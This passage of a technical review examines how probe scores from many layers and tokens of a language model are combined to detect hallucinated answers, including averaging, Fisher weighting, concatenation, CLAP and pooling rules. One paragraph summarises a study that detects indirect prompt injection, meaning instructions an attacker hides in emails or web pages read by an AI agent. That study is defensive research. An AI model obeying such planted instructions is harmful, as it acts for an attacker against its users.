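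Guo and colleagues use a version of this model in which each answer has one offset shared by all layers and a separate random error at each layer. Their estimates of the shared and separate variances imply a correlation of very roughly 0.4 to 0.6, lower than in the illustration, so averaging should have helped more than it did. For Llama-2-7B on HELM, the implied correlation is about 0.54 and the selected layer has a signal-to-noise ratio of 1.39. The formula then gives about 1.87 for the mean of 32 layers, but the measured value was 1.66. Much of the shortfall is probably because the formula assumes that all 32 layers are as good as the selected one.

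### When a weak layer makes the average worse

Suppose there are only two layers, with signal-to-noise ratios D₁ and D₂, where D₁ is the larger. Their equal-weight mean has the ratio

(D₁ + D₂) / √(2 + 2r)

This exceeds D₁ only if D₂/D₁ is greater than √(2 + 2r) − 1. For r = 0.75, the threshold is 0.87. Averaging a layer that has an AUROC of 0.84 with another layer would then help if the other layer's AUROC were 0.82, but hurt if it were 0.79. With uncorrelated errors, the threshold falls to 0.41, so even a much weaker layer can help. Early layers are weak, but their errors may be less correlated with those of the middle layers, so the formula alone doesn't settle whether to include them.

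Averaging logits partly reduces the problem of uninformative layers, because a well-calibrated probe on such a layer gives logits close to zero and hardly moves the mean. Under the Gaussian model, the spread of a calibrated probe's logits equals its signal-to-noise ratio, so even an unweighted mean gives a layer with half the ratio half the influence. Guo and colleagues removed this mild weighting in one control by rescaling each layer's logits to the same spread before averaging. AUROC fell for all six models on TrueFalse, by up to 1.14 points, and changed by less than half a point on the other two datasets.

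### Fisher weighting

Instead of leaving the weights to the probes' calibration, one can compute the best ones. Fisher's linear discriminant, a standard statistical method, gives the weighted sum with the highest possible signal-to-noise ratio:

w = Σ⁻¹d

Here d lists the gap between the classes at each layer, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the layer scores within each class, averaged over the two classes. Multiplying by the inverse of Σ gives less weight to layers whose scores vary a lot or repeat what other layers contain.

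The weights can even be negative. For example, if a good layer has D₁ = 1.4, a weak one has D₂ = 0.7, and r = 0.75, the Fisher weights are proportional to D₁ − rD₂ = 0.875 and D₂ − rD₁ = −0.35. The weak layer's score contains little evidence about the answer but much of the error that both layers share, so subtracting a fraction of that score cancels some of the error. Under the Gaussian model, the good layer alone has an AUROC of 0.839. Equal weighting lowers it to 0.786, and Fisher weighting raises it to 0.855. If real layers looked like this, learned weights could do much better than equal ones.

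At the other extreme they can't matter at all. If all layers are equally good and equally correlated, symmetry makes the plain mean the best weighted sum. To find out where real layers lie between these cases, Guo and colleagues derived an exact expression for R, the best achievable signal-to-noise ratio divided by that of the plain mean:

R² = χ² + (1 − t)² / (1 − θ)

The derivation splits the layer scores into their mean and the differences between layers. χ is the signal-to-noise ratio of the best combination of differences alone, relative to that of the mean. θ is the share of the mean's within-class variance that the differences predict, and t is the part of the mean's class gap that the same prediction accounts for. The last term therefore describes what is left of the mean after subtracting that prediction. The subtraction helps by removing noise, but it also removes signal.

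For Llama-2-7B on HaluEval2, the training data gave χ = 0.696, θ = 0.479 and t = 0.458. The differences between layers clearly contain information about errors, since on their own they reach 70% of the mean's signal-to-noise ratio. But subtracting what they predict would remove 46% of the mean's class gap along with 48% of its variance. The result is

R² = 0.484 + 0.294/0.521 = 1.048

so R is 1.024, and perfect weights would improve the signal-to-noise ratio by 2.4%. If t had been zero, the improvement would have been 55%. The differences and the mean largely contain the same evidence, and this held in all 18 conditions, with R between 1.02 and 1.12 on the training data.

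Even these small gains mostly disappeared on held-out data. Fisher weighting averaged an AUROC of 0.896 and the plain mean 0.897. Fisher weighting scored higher in six of the 18 conditions, by at most 0.56 points, and lower in the other twelve, by at most 0.72. The weights sometimes improved the signal-to-noise ratio without improving the ranking. For Qwen2.5-32B on TrueFalse, the held-out ratio was 9% higher with Fisher weights, but both methods had an AUROC of 0.985 because almost every wrong answer already ranked above almost every right one.

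More elaborate inputs helped little or not at all. Guo and colleagues trained classifiers on the shape of the logit curve across layers, including its slope and range. The best of these scored 0.6 points higher than the mean, while a larger set of features scored up to 1.0 points lower. Replacing the mean with the median changed AUROC by at most 0.3 points.

### The cost of estimating weights

The plain mean requires no estimates beyond the probes. Fisher weighting also requires an estimate of the covariance matrix, which for m layers has m(m+1)/2 distinct entries, or 528 for 32 layers and 2,080 for 64.

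To test how much Fisher weighting depends on the amount of training data, Guo and colleagues recomputed the Fisher weights from smaller and smaller portions of the data, keeping the probes and the plain mean fixed. With one sixteenth of the data, Fisher weighting fell below the plain mean in every condition, by 0.2 to 9.2 points. The largest loss was for Qwen2.5-32B on HELM, where about 75 examples of the rarer class remained for estimating the 2,080 entries. On the training examples, however, the apparent advantage R rose from at most 1.12 to as much as 1.59 as the data shrank, which is the usual sign of overfitting.

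The design's strength is that it isolates the effect of learning the weights from fewer labels, but it doesn't simulate a project with few labels, because the layer probes were always trained on the full training set. With a sixteenth of the labels, the probes would also be worse, and both ways of combining them would perform worse. The number of covariance entries also somewhat overstates how hard the weights are to learn, because the finished rule has only one weight per layer. A logistic regression on 64 layer scores would fit 65 numbers.

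Economists call a similar result the forecast combination puzzle. A simple average of several forecasts often beats a combination with estimated "optimal" weights. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of more than fifty years of this research, explains that the possible gain from better weights is often too small to make up for the error in estimating them. *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023) illustrates this with two forecasts whose best weights are exactly one half each. Weights estimated from a finite sample will miss one half by some amount, which makes the combined forecast worse than the simple average. The layer scores fit this account well, since R was close to 1 before any estimation error.

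Detectors that learn more from many layers tend to need more labels. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, found that a probe on one layer and one token approached its best performance with fewer labels than a probe on every layer and token. The larger probe performed better when labels were plentiful.

Shrinkage reduces the estimation error by pulling the covariance matrix toward a simpler one:

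Σ(α) = (1 − α)Σ + αvI

where I is the identity matrix and v is the average variance of the layer scores. At α = 0 this is ordinary Fisher weighting. As α grows, the correlations between layers count for less, and at α = 1 each layer's weight is simply proportional to its class gap. The method then no longer subtracts one layer from another on the strength of a badly measured correlation.

The table compares Fisher weighting with the plain mean, in AUROC points, when the weights come from one sixteenth of the training data.

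| Model and dataset | Layers | No shrinkage | Best shrinkage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, TrueFalse | 28 | −0.16 | +0.19 |
| Llama-2-7B, HELM | 32 | −4.06 | +0.02 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, HaluEval2 | 64 | −8.50 | +0.58 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, HELM | 64 | −9.23 | +0.08 |

Shrinkage repairs almost all of the damage but adds very little beyond that. With the full training data, the best shrinkage beat the plain mean by 0.24 points on average and by 0.79 at most. These figures overstate the gain from choosing α in advance, because Guo and colleagues picked the best α for each condition using the held-out results. With one sixteenth of the data, the best values of α lay between 0.55 and 1, so the best weights depended little on the estimated correlations.

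### All layers or a selected band?

In Lee and colleagues' study, averaging all layers scored 0.010 lower than using their five selected layers, and also scored below the single oracle layer. In Guo and colleagues' study, averaging all layers worked best. It beat the selected layer in all 18 conditions, and it beat the averages of the first and second halves of the network in the nine conditions where those were tested. The two results don't strictly contradict each other, because half a network is a much cruder selection than five layers chosen by cross-validation, which Guo and colleagues did not test. The reason the weak layers did harm in one study and apparently none in the other is still unexplained.

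The datasets probably account for most of it. Nearly all of the loss in Lee and colleagues' comparison comes from TruthfulQA, where averaging all layers scored 0.916 and LayerMix scored 0.942. On FaithDial the two were about level, at 0.958 and 0.957. TruthfulQA is also the dataset on which their layers differ most in quality. A probe a quarter of the way up the network scored 0.855 there, and the oracle layer scored 0.940. The corresponding scores were 0.941 and 0.961 on HaluEval-Dialogue, and 0.934 and 0.954 on FaithDial. Under the Gaussian formula, these scores imply that the quarter-depth layer has about 68% of the best layer's signal-to-noise ratio on TruthfulQA and 89% on each of the others. With r = 0.75, a second layer needs 87% to be worth adding. The true correlations are unknown, so it is partly luck that these numbers fall so close to the threshold, but averaging did the most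 harm on the dataset where the weak layers were weakest.

Overfitting may add to this. TruthfulQA is the smallest of the three datasets, with 4,135 examples. About 3,300 are available for training in each fold, which is fewer than the number of dimensions in any of the three models. Under these conditions, a probe trained on an uninformative layer can be confidently wrong on new answers and have too much influence on the average. Guo and colleagues' probes took short head vectors as input and had more than a thousand training examples of each class, so their probes on weak layers were more likely to give suitably cautious scores. Neither paper tests this explanation.

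Each head's output is specific to its layer, while the residual stream carries earlier updates forward, so scores from heads should overlap less and gain more from averaging. This helps explain why averaging beat a single layer by so much in HalluTracer. But averaging all layers of the residual stream also worked well there, so using the residual stream can't be the only reason the same average did badly on TruthfulQA.

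The choice of token may also matter. Lee and colleagues use the hidden state at the last token of the supplied text, which can be a different word in every example, and the first few layers mainly encode that word. Guo and colleagues use the last token of the prompt. If the prompt template always ends the same way, early layers at that token have less irrelevant variation for a probe to fit. No experiment varies only the token.

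Averaging probabilities instead of logits is the least likely cause. LayerMix averages probabilities and HalluTracer averages logits, but when Guo and colleagues tried both on the same probes, averaging probabilities scored at most 0.18 points better and at most 0.36 points worse than averaging logits. *Enhancing Uncertainty Estimation in LLMs with Expectation of Aggregated Internal Belief* (2025) found a clear advantage for logits, but it used no trained probes. It averaged the model's vocabulary logits over the last layers and measured how well stated confidence matched accuracy.

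Selecting a band of layers by cross-validation looks like the safer default for a new model and dataset. On Lee and colleagues' three datasets, it never scored more than 0.001 below using every layer, and on TruthfulQA it scored 0.026 higher. If there are too few labels to rank the layers reliably, the plain mean over all layers is a reasonable fallback. It beat their middle-layer probe on average, though not on TruthfulQA.

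### Errors in a model's own answers

Both comparisons with a single layer use supplied answers or statements, so neither directly tests whether averaging improves detection of a model's own errors.

On TruthfulQA, Guo and colleagues' fourth benchmark, HalluTracer did have to predict errors in the models' own answers, which GPT-5.4 labelled. Its AUROC ranged from 0.71 to 0.81 across the six models, and on five of them it beat SIVR-PD, which learns how to combine layers. These results show that the averaged score works on generated answers, but not that averaging is the reason, because there is no single-layer result for this benchmark.

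*Pre-Generation Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models via Soft-Target Attention Probing* (2026) gives some indirect support for averaging. It trained probes at five depths to predict errors before the model began its answer, and found that the useful information was spread across the network and that the best layer varied with the model and the task. Averaging should therefore help, if only by reducing the effect of choosing a bad layer, although the layers could all contain the same information.

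The most direct evidence comes from an older paper, *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?* (CH-Wang, Van Durme and colleagues, 2023). The researchers had Llama-2-13b summarise news articles, reply in conversations using a given fact, and describe restaurants from a list of attributes. Human annotators marked every passage that the source material did not support, so a claim could count as an error even if it was true. The researchers trained two probes per layer, one on the attention output and one on the feed-forward output, and used logistic regression to learn a weight for each probe's prediction. They compared this ensemble with the best single probe, chosen on validation data.

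The ensemble raised F1 for whole responses from 0.73 to 0.75 on summaries, from 0.93 to 0.94 on conversations and from 0.89 to 0.90 on restaurant descriptions. None of these improvements was statistically significant, and CH-Wang and colleagues concluded that they had no evidence that different layers detect different kinds of error. When they trained on artificially edited examples and tested on the model's own responses, all the probes did much worse, but the ensemble still beat the single probe by one to three points of F1. They did not try equal weights, so we can't tell from their experiment whether learning the weights increased or reduced the gain.

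## Do probes trained jointly on many layers do better?

Score averaging trains each layer's probe separately, while joint training fits the weights for all layers at once. A joint probe can use relations between layers, such as a change between layers 16 and 24 that is common in wrong answers but not visible in either layer alone. It also has many more weights than a single-layer probe to fit to the same number of labelled answers.

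### Concatenation

The simplest joint method is concatenation, which joins the hidden states of m layers end to end and trains one logistic probe on the result. Its logit is

w₁·h₁ + w₂·h₂ + … + wₘ·hₘ + b

where each layer has its own weight vector. With 4,096 dimensions per layer, the probe has 4,097 parameters for one layer, 20,481 for five and 131,073 for 32. A training set of 5,000 answers has slightly more examples than the one-layer probe has parameters. The 32-layer probe has 26 parameters for every example.

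Simpler methods are special cases of this formula. If all the weight vectors except one are zero, the formula gives a single-layer probe. If the weight vectors come from separately trained probes and each is divided by m, it gives the average of their logits. The best possible concatenated probe is therefore at least as good as either, but training with a few thousand labels may not find anything close to it.

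### What a neighbouring layer adds

Because each layer adds an update to the residual stream, h(17) = h(16) + u, where u is the update. A probe on both layers computes

w₁·h(16) + w₂·h(17) = (w₁ + w₂)·h(16) + w₂·u

Concatenating two neighbouring layers is thus the same as concatenating one layer with the update u, which contains any new information. To use u alone, the probe's two weight vectors must cancel on the part that the layers share, so w₁ = −w₂. If the update is a tenth as long as the hidden state, the weights must be about ten times as large to have the same effect on the score. This makes the L2 penalty at least a hundred times as large, because it grows with the square of the weights. A strong penalty therefore makes the probe behave much like a probe on the average of the two hidden states. A weak penalty lets the probe use the difference between the layers, but also lets it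 fit the noise in that difference.

The differences between adjacent layers contain some evidence of errors. In the paired-example setting, Lee and colleagues trained a logistic probe on these differences and obtained an AUROC of 0.810, compared with 0.952 for a probe on the oracle layer.

Concatenation also changes the effect of a given regularisation strength. Suppose m layers were identical. The probe could split one weight vector w into m equal parts without changing its predictions, which would reduce the penalty from (λ/2)‖w‖² to (λ/2)‖w‖²/m. With the same C, the penalty is therefore about five times weaker for five nearly identical layers than for one. A fair comparison has to tune C separately for the concatenated probe.

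### Compressing layers before joining them

Another remedy is to shrink each layer first with principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions along which the hidden states vary most. With 50 components per layer, five layers give 250 inputs instead of 20,480. But the directions with the most variation may have little to do with errors. In Lee and colleagues' data, the direction between the average right and average wrong hidden state accounts for less than 3% of the variance. Reducing the oracle layer to 100 dimensions with a closely related method lowered AUROC from 0.952 to 0.929.

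Partial least squares uses the labels to choose its directions, which makes it better suited to small datasets. Lee and colleagues found that probes on three such directions beat probes on the full hidden state with 200 or fewer training examples, but did worse with 500 or more. They tested this on single layers. A probe on concatenated layers has more dimensions to fit, so the crossover probably occurs at a larger number of examples.

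Ostmeier, Axelrod and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness*, compressed the network much further, to one number per attention head. If a head gives the tokens it attends to the weights p₁, p₂ and so on, which sum to 1, the number is

1 − (p₁² + p₂² + …)

This measure is zero when the head attends to a single token and 0.9 when it attends evenly to ten. Ostmeier and colleagues averaged it over the tokens of a section, such as the answer, and trained a logistic probe on the averages from every head in every layer. An L1 penalty, which is proportional to the absolute size of each weight, sets many weights to exactly zero. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads, so this probe covers every layer with a quarter of the parameters of an ordinary one-layer probe.

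The trained weights helped only on the kinds of question the probe was trained on. A mean over the heads, with no training, had an average AUROC of 0.736 across five models and five datasets. A last-layer hidden-state probe transferred to a new domain reached 0.739.

### When concatenation scores below a single layer

Lee and colleagues compared their one-layer probe with twelve alternatives. For one of these, they concatenated activations from the layers a quarter, half and three-quarters of the way up the network and trained a logistic probe on the result. Its AUROC averaged 0.870 over three models and three datasets, while a probe on the oracle layer scored 0.952.

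Overfitting seems unlikely to explain this, even though the concatenated probe has about three times as many weights as the one-layer probe. Lee and colleagues gave both the same strong penalty (C = 0.001). By the argument above, joining three layers weakens that penalty by a factor of three at most, and removing the penalty from a one-layer probe lowered its AUROC only to 0.928. Probes on the three individual layers scored 0.910, 0.941 and 0.934, all higher than the concatenated probe.

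Overfitting could still be responsible, because the concatenated probe had more dimensions than training examples on two of the three datasets. A training score far above 0.870 would have been evidence of overfitting, but Lee and colleagues did not publish the training score. A fault in the fitting, such as a solver that stopped too early, could also explain the result. Their other joint methods also did poorly. For example, a probe trained on 15 layers, each reduced to one number, scored 0.862. Lee and colleagues describe these methods as tests of hypotheses about geometry rather than as serious competitors, so they may not have tuned them much.

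In *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) found a much smaller loss on a different task. They trained probes to predict whether the latest material an AI agent had received, such as an email or a web page, contained an indirect prompt injection, which is an instruction that an attacker has hidden in it. They tested the probes on attacks, tasks and agent instructions that were not in the training data. At four depths in Qwen3-8B, they compared a linear probe on one layer with a linear probe on three adjacent layers joined together.

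| Input | Mean AUROC | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer | 0.964 | 0.948 | 0.972 |
| Three adjacent layers | 0.956 | 0.921 | 0.971 |

The best results with and without concatenation are almost equal, and most of the difference comes from the poor results. The optimiser may explain part of it. Dong and colleagues used AdamW, which changes each weight by roughly the learning rate at every step, so concatenating three nearly identical layers makes the logit change about three times as fast. In a separate sweep, tripling the learning rate of their one-layer probes lowered the mean AUROC from 0.969 to 0.965, half the loss from concatenation.

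This experiment shows that adding adjacent layers doesn't always help, even with about 32,000 training examples, more than twice the number of weights in the probe. It is weaker evidence about error detection, because the label describes the text the model has read, and a property of that text is probably easier to detect than an error in the model's own answer.

### Adding a layer only when it helps

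A greedy search starts with the best single layer and tries adding others one at a time, so the number of layers isn't fixed in advance. In *Rethinking LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used this method to predict how a large model would grade solutions to mathematics and science problems. Llama-3-8B-Instruct generated the solutions, and DeepSeek-V3 scored each from 1 to 5 on five qualities, including logicality and factuality. The researchers then ran each solution through a smaller model and trained a probe on that model's hidden states to predict the score.

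For each of four small models, Li and colleagues ranked the layers by cross-validation, using 50 principal components and a few summary statistics from each layer. From the top five layers, they started with the best and added the next only if it improved the result. They then listed the best probe across the models for each of the five qualities on three datasets, once for predicting the exact score and once for predicting whether it was high or low. Of these 30 probes, 26 used a single layer and four used two.

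A second layer seldom added anything measurable, but the design of the search made this result more likely. The search included only layers that did well individually, and these probably resemble one another. It never tried pairing the best layer with a weaker one that might complement it, and it broke ties in favour of fewer layers. The datasets were also tiny. One of the four two-layer probes came from a dataset of just 85 solutions, 17 of them in the test set, so a single solution could have decided whether the second layer was kept.

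### Stacking

Stacking, a compromise between averaging and concatenation, trains one probe per layer and then a second classifier on the probes' outputs. For 32 layers, the second classifier needs only 33 parameters. CH-Wang and colleagues' ensemble and the Fisher weights tested by Guo and colleagues are both forms of stacking, but neither clearly improved on its simpler alternative.

*Cross-Layer Attention Probing for Fine-Grained Hallucination Detection* found a similar result. It trained two probes per layer of Gemma-2B on 2,000 TriviaQA answers, then froze them and trained a logistic regression on their outputs. On new TriviaQA questions, this stack scored 0.773, compared with 0.777 for the best single probe. On questions about which country a city is in, the stack scored 0.664 and the single probe 0.723. The second gap is large but uncertain, because each score had a standard deviation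 of more than 0.04 across runs.

Stacking can fail if both stages train on the same answers. A probe that has memorised its training data is very accurate on it, so the second classifier gives that probe a large weight. The usual solution is cross-validation, in which each first-stage probe scores only answers it did not train on, and the second classifier learns from those scores. The paper does not mention using it, and if it was not used, that may explain part of the loss.

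### How CLAP works

The main method in the same paper, cross-layer attention probing or CLAP, can weight the layers differently for each answer. It does this with a small transformer that treats the layers as a sequence, much as a language model treats the words of a sentence. For a model with 32 layers and 4,096 dimensions, it works as follows:

1. Collect the hidden state after every layer at the end of the answer, which gives 32 vectors.
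2. Multiply each vector by a learned matrix, the same one for every layer, to reduce it to 128 numbers.
3. Arrange the 32 short vectors in layer order and put an extra learned vector, called the CLS token, in front. CLS is short for "classification". This vector starts out the same for every answer.
4. Pass the sequence through a transformer encoder with one or two layers of its own, so that the CLS token collects information from the 32 vectors.
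5. Apply a linear classifier to the final CLS vector to get the probability of an error.

In the fourth step, the encoder computes a query vector q from the CLS token, and a key kₗ and a value vₗ from the vector for each layer ℓ. In its simplest form, the attention weight on layer ℓ is

aₗ = exp(q·kₗ/√d) / Σⱼ exp(q·kⱼ/√d)

where d is the length of the query and key vectors and the sum runs over the whole sequence. The encoder then adds the weighted average of the values to the CLS vector. Since the keys depend on the hidden states, one answer may give most weight to layer 14 and another to layer 25. A concatenated linear probe always applies the same weights.

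For Llama-7B, CLAP has 862,000 parameters with one encoder layer and 1.1 million with two. The projection matrix accounts for about 524,000 in either case. Increasing the projected vectors beyond 128 dimensions had little effect on the two trivia tasks.

### CLAP's results on generated answers

The main experiments cover three tasks and five models of two to eight billion parameters. TriviaQA and Natural Questions contain questions with short factual answers, while StrategyQA has yes-or-no questions that take several steps of reasoning. The models wrote their own answers, so this is the generated-answer setting. The probes were trained on at most 5,000 questions per task.

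The table gives AUROC averaged over the tasks. For the "single answer" columns, the model picked its most probable token at each step. For the "sampled answers" columns, the probes also trained on eight or ten randomly sampled answers per question and were tested on sampled answers.

| Model | Last-layer linear, single answer | CLAP, single answer | Last-layer linear, sampled answers | CLAP, sampled answers |
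|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | 0.777 | 0.781 | 0.888 | 0.899 |
| Alpaca-7B | 0.852 | 0.866 | 0.860 | 0.881 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.884 | 0.885 | 0.931 | 0.933 |
| Gemma-2B | 0.702 | 0.727 | 0.734 | 0.765 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.661 | 0.681 | 0.735 | 0.749 |

(The last row omits Natural Questions, where more than 95% of the answers were wrong.)

CLAP beats the linear probe in every row, by an average of 0.013 on single answers and 0.016 on sampled ones. Its average lead over a small nonlinear network on the last layer is about 0.010 in both cases. The sampled-answer test appears to pool the answers to all questions. The paper presents the results as evidence that CLAP can separate right from wrong answers to the same question, but testing that directly requires computing AUROC within each question, as Sharma and colleagues do.

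How answers were grouped into training batches mattered more than the architecture. When the probes were trained on sampled answers, putting all the answers to a question in the same batch raised the linear probe's AUROC on sampled answers from 0.775 to 0.888 for Llama-7B and from 0.809 to 0.931 for Vicuna-7B. CLAP improved by similar amounts. A linear probe's loss has no suboptimal local minima, so the grouping should hardly matter once training has converged. The large effect suggests that some probes had not converged, which makes differences of 0.01 between architectures hard to trust.

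### How much of the gain comes from leaving the last layer?

The probes in the table read only the last layer, which is usually a poor choice. In an earlier paper from the same group, *Towards Improving Open-box Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models (LLMs)*, Suresh, Aljundi and colleagues (2024) trained a linear probe on each layer of Llama-7B and Alpaca-7B, using the same three tasks. Choosing one layer on validation data beat the last-layer linear probe by an average of 0.014, based on the individual results (the published summary gives 0.012). On the same two models, CLAP's average gain over the last layer was 0.009. The two papers had different baseline scores, so this comparison is rough, but it leaves little reason to think that CLAP does better than one well-chosen layer on familiar questions.

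An ablation in the CLAP paper compares CLAP with concatenation. All the probes were trained on answers by Llama-7B. The two right-hand columns show their results on the questions about cities, which were not in the training data.

| Probe | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | TriviaQA to cities | Natural Questions to cities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer, linear | 0.820 | 0.859 | – | – |
| Concatenation, 128 numbers per layer | 0.827 | 0.870 | 0.567 | 0.541 |
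| Concatenation, 4,096 numbers per layer | 0.831 | 0.871 | 0.575 | 0.539 |
| CLAP, one encoder layer | 0.818 | 0.858 | 0.544 | 0.528 |
| CLAP, two encoder layers | 0.820 | 0.866 | 0.574 | 0.558 |

On familiar questions, plain concatenation beats CLAP, and it beats the last layer by just over 0.01. So a linear probe on all 32 layers can work with 5,000 training answers, even though it did poorly in Lee and colleagues' study.

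The projection to 128 numbers probably doesn't restrict the concatenated probe. If no nonlinear step follows the projection, and the paper mentions none, the probe is still a weighted sum of the original hidden states, with one weight vector per layer. These 32 vectors span at most 32 dimensions, so a shared projection to 128 can represent any choice of weights. The probe has 528,000 parameters, but it can express only the same functions as plain concatenation, which has 131,073. This would explain why its scores hardly change with the size of the projection, and it shows that the number of parameters can be a poor guide to the risk of overfitting.

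On the city questions, the paper reports significant gains for CLAP over a concatenated probe of similar size. The differences are 0.006 and 0.014, while the standard deviations across three runs range from 0.010 to 0.026. All the scores in those columns are also close to chance, so this ablation gives very little support to the idea that attention across layers makes a probe transfer better.

### Transfer to new kinds of question

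A broader test in the paper compares CLAP with several ways of using one linear probe per layer. Besides TriviaQA and Natural Questions, it includes three question sets built from the Wikidata database, about cities, athletes' birth dates and film casts. Training on one dataset and testing on another gives 20 combinations. The table shows CLAP's average gain in AUROC as a percentage of the other method's score.

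| Model | Last layer | Layer chosen on validation data | Most confident layer | Majority vote of all layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | +4.9 | +2.1 | +4.9 | +1.7 |
| Alpaca-7B | +0.9 | +1.4 | +1.1 | +1.3 |
| Vicuna-7B | +5.1 | +1.3 | −1.8 | +5.2 |
| Gemma-2B | +6.3 | +3.6 | +1.4 | +3.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | +2.4 | −1.6 | −2.2 | +5.9 |

The fairest comparison for CLAP is with the layer chosen on validation data, since that choice uses only the training domain. CLAP does better on four of the five models, with an average gain of 1.4% over all five. At an AUROC of 0.60, that gain would be less than 0.01. Using the most confident layer for each answer does better than CLAP on two of the models. CLAP's advantage over the last layer is more convincing, but choosing a layer on validation data would already provide much of it.

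These results are the best evidence for CLAP because they cover many combinations and compare it with more than the last layer. But the test didn't include a concatenated probe, so we can't tell whether the gain comes from attention or simply from using all the layers.

### The rerun on supplied answers

Lee and colleagues trained CLAP from its official code on the same hidden states they used for LayerMix, their method of averaging selected layers.

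| Method | TruthfulQA | HaluEval-Dialogue | FaithDial | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer | 0.895 | 0.936 | 0.917 | 0.918 |
| CLAP | 0.896 | 0.953 | 0.935 | 0.928 |
| Middle layer | 0.924 | 0.954 | 0.946 | 0.941 |
| LayerMix | 0.942 | 0.962 | 0.957 | 0.954 |

LayerMix scored higher than CLAP in all nine combinations of model and dataset. CLAP beat the last layer by 0.010, close to the margin in its own paper. Here, though, a linear probe on the middle layer beat CLAP without any search for the best layer.

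The rerun used supplied answers, whereas CLAP's designers built and tested it on answers the model had generated. Lee and colleagues acknowledge this and say that their results do not cast doubt on CLAP's published scores. The difference could matter a great deal, because errors in a model's own answers may have a more complicated pattern than those in the paired examples Lee and colleagues used. On those examples, a nonlinear network on the oracle layer never differed from a linear probe by more than 0.002, so a flexible method could improve little on a linear one.

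Two differences in training may also have affected the comparison. Lee and colleagues used three-fold cross-validation for CLAP and five-fold for the other methods, so CLAP trained on 67% of the examples instead of 80%. They also trained CLAP with a contrastive loss, which pulls together the representations of answers with the same label, while the CLAP paper describes using only the ordinary classification loss.

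The amount of training data may be the larger problem. LayerMix's lead shrank as the datasets grew, from 0.046 on TruthfulQA (4,135 examples) to 0.022 on FaithDial (5,848) and 0.009 on HaluEval-Dialogue (20,000). The datasets differ in other ways, but one would expect this pattern if CLAP needs more labels than a set of separate linear probes.

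## How should information from many tokens be combined?

CLAP and LayerMix read many layers at one token. A detector can also read one layer at many tokens, from either the answer or the prompt. Texts differ in length, so the probe needs a pooling rule that reduces any number of hidden states or scores to one. The best rule depends on whether an error changes the hidden state of a single token or has a weaker effect on the hidden states of all later tokens.

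### Five pooling rules

Suppose an answer has n tokens with hidden states h₁ to hₙ, all from the same layer. A linear probe gives token i the score sᵢ = w·hᵢ + b. The simplest ways of turning these scores into one are:

| Rule | Score of the answer |
|---|---|
| Last token | sₙ |
| Mean pooling | (s₁ + … + sₙ) / n |
| Maximum pooling | the largest of s₁, …, sₙ |
| Top-k pooling | the mean of the k largest scores |
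| Attention pooling | α₁s₁ + … + αₙsₙ, where αᵢ = exp(q·hᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(q·hⱼ) |

With a linear probe, averaging the hidden states and scoring the result gives the same answer as averaging the token scores. This holds for mean pooling and for attention pooling, which papers usually describe as a weighted average of vectors, but not for the maximum. Taking the largest value in each dimension produces a vector that may not match any single token's hidden state. Scoring that vector is a different method from taking the highest token score, and often a better one.

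In attention pooling, the learned query vector q determines how much weight each token gets, and w determines how its hidden state affects the error score. If q = βw for some number β, the weights are proportional to exp(βsᵢ), so the result is the mean when β is zero and approaches the maximum as β grows. However, attention pooling has to learn which tokens matter from labels that apply only to whole answers.

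### One wrong token in six

The example below uses invented scores for a wrong answer, "Sydney is the capital of Australia", and a right answer, "Canberra is the capital of Australia", with each word treated as one token. The probe detects the error at "Sydney" but also raises a false alarm at "capital" in the right answer.

| Answer | Sydney / Canberra | is | the | capital | of | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
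| Wrong | 3.0 | −0.6 | −1.2 | −0.6 | −1.2 | −0.6 |
| Right | −1.8 | −0.6 | −1.2 | 3.2 | −1.2 | −0.6 |

For top-k pooling, let k be 2. For attention pooling, suppose the query vector gives names higher scores, so that q·h is 2 at the first token and 0 elsewhere. The first token then has a weight of 0.60 and each of the others 0.08.

| Rule | Wrong answer | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | −0.60 | −0.60 |
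| Mean | −0.20 | −0.37 |
| Maximum | 3.00 | 3.20 |
| Top-2 | 1.20 | 1.30 |
| Attention | 1.45 | −1.11 |

The mean ranks the two answers correctly, but it dilutes the error, giving the wrong answer an error probability of only 0.45. The maximum ranks the right answer as more suspicious because the false alarm in it scores higher than the real error in the wrong answer. Averaging the top two scores lowers both answers' scores but still ranks them in the wrong order. The last token's score doesn't distinguish the answers in this example, although in a real model attention could carry some evidence about "Sydney" forward to "Australia".

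Attention pooling does best here only because its query vector gives extra weight to the informative token. If it gave the same extra weight to "capital", the wrong answer would score −0.41 and the right one 1.47, which is a worse error than taking the maximum produces.

### Why answer length matters

A simple model shows how answer length affects error detection with the mean and the maximum token score. Suppose each token's score has independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, and an error raises one token's score by 4. In an answer of n tokens, the error raises the mean score by 4/n, while the noise in the mean has a standard deviation of 1/√n. The signal-to-noise ratio is therefore 4/√n, which shrinks as the answer gets longer. The maximum also becomes less reliable with length, because more tokens create more chances of a false alarm, but it degrades much more slowly.

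| Tokens in the answer | 6 | 60 | 740 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC of the mean | 0.88 | 0.64 | 0.54 |
| AUROC of the maximum | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.87 |

The mean works better than the maximum if the error instead leaves a faint trace in every token. If it raises all 60 scores by 0.5, the mean has an AUROC of 0.997 and the maximum only about 0.8. Real hidden states probably contain both concentrated and spread-out evidence, since attention copies information from a wrong name into later tokens. Noise is also correlated across tokens, which limits the benefit of averaging, as it does for neighbouring layers.

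### HaMI: learning from the most suspicious tokens

*Robust Hallucination Detection in LLMs via Adaptive Token Selection* (Niu, Haddadi and Pang, 2025) presents HaMI, a method based on multiple instance learning, in which labels apply to bags of items instead of single items. A bag is positive if at least one item in it is. HaMI treats each answer as a bag of tokens, which should contain a few suspicious tokens if the answer is wrong and none if it is right.

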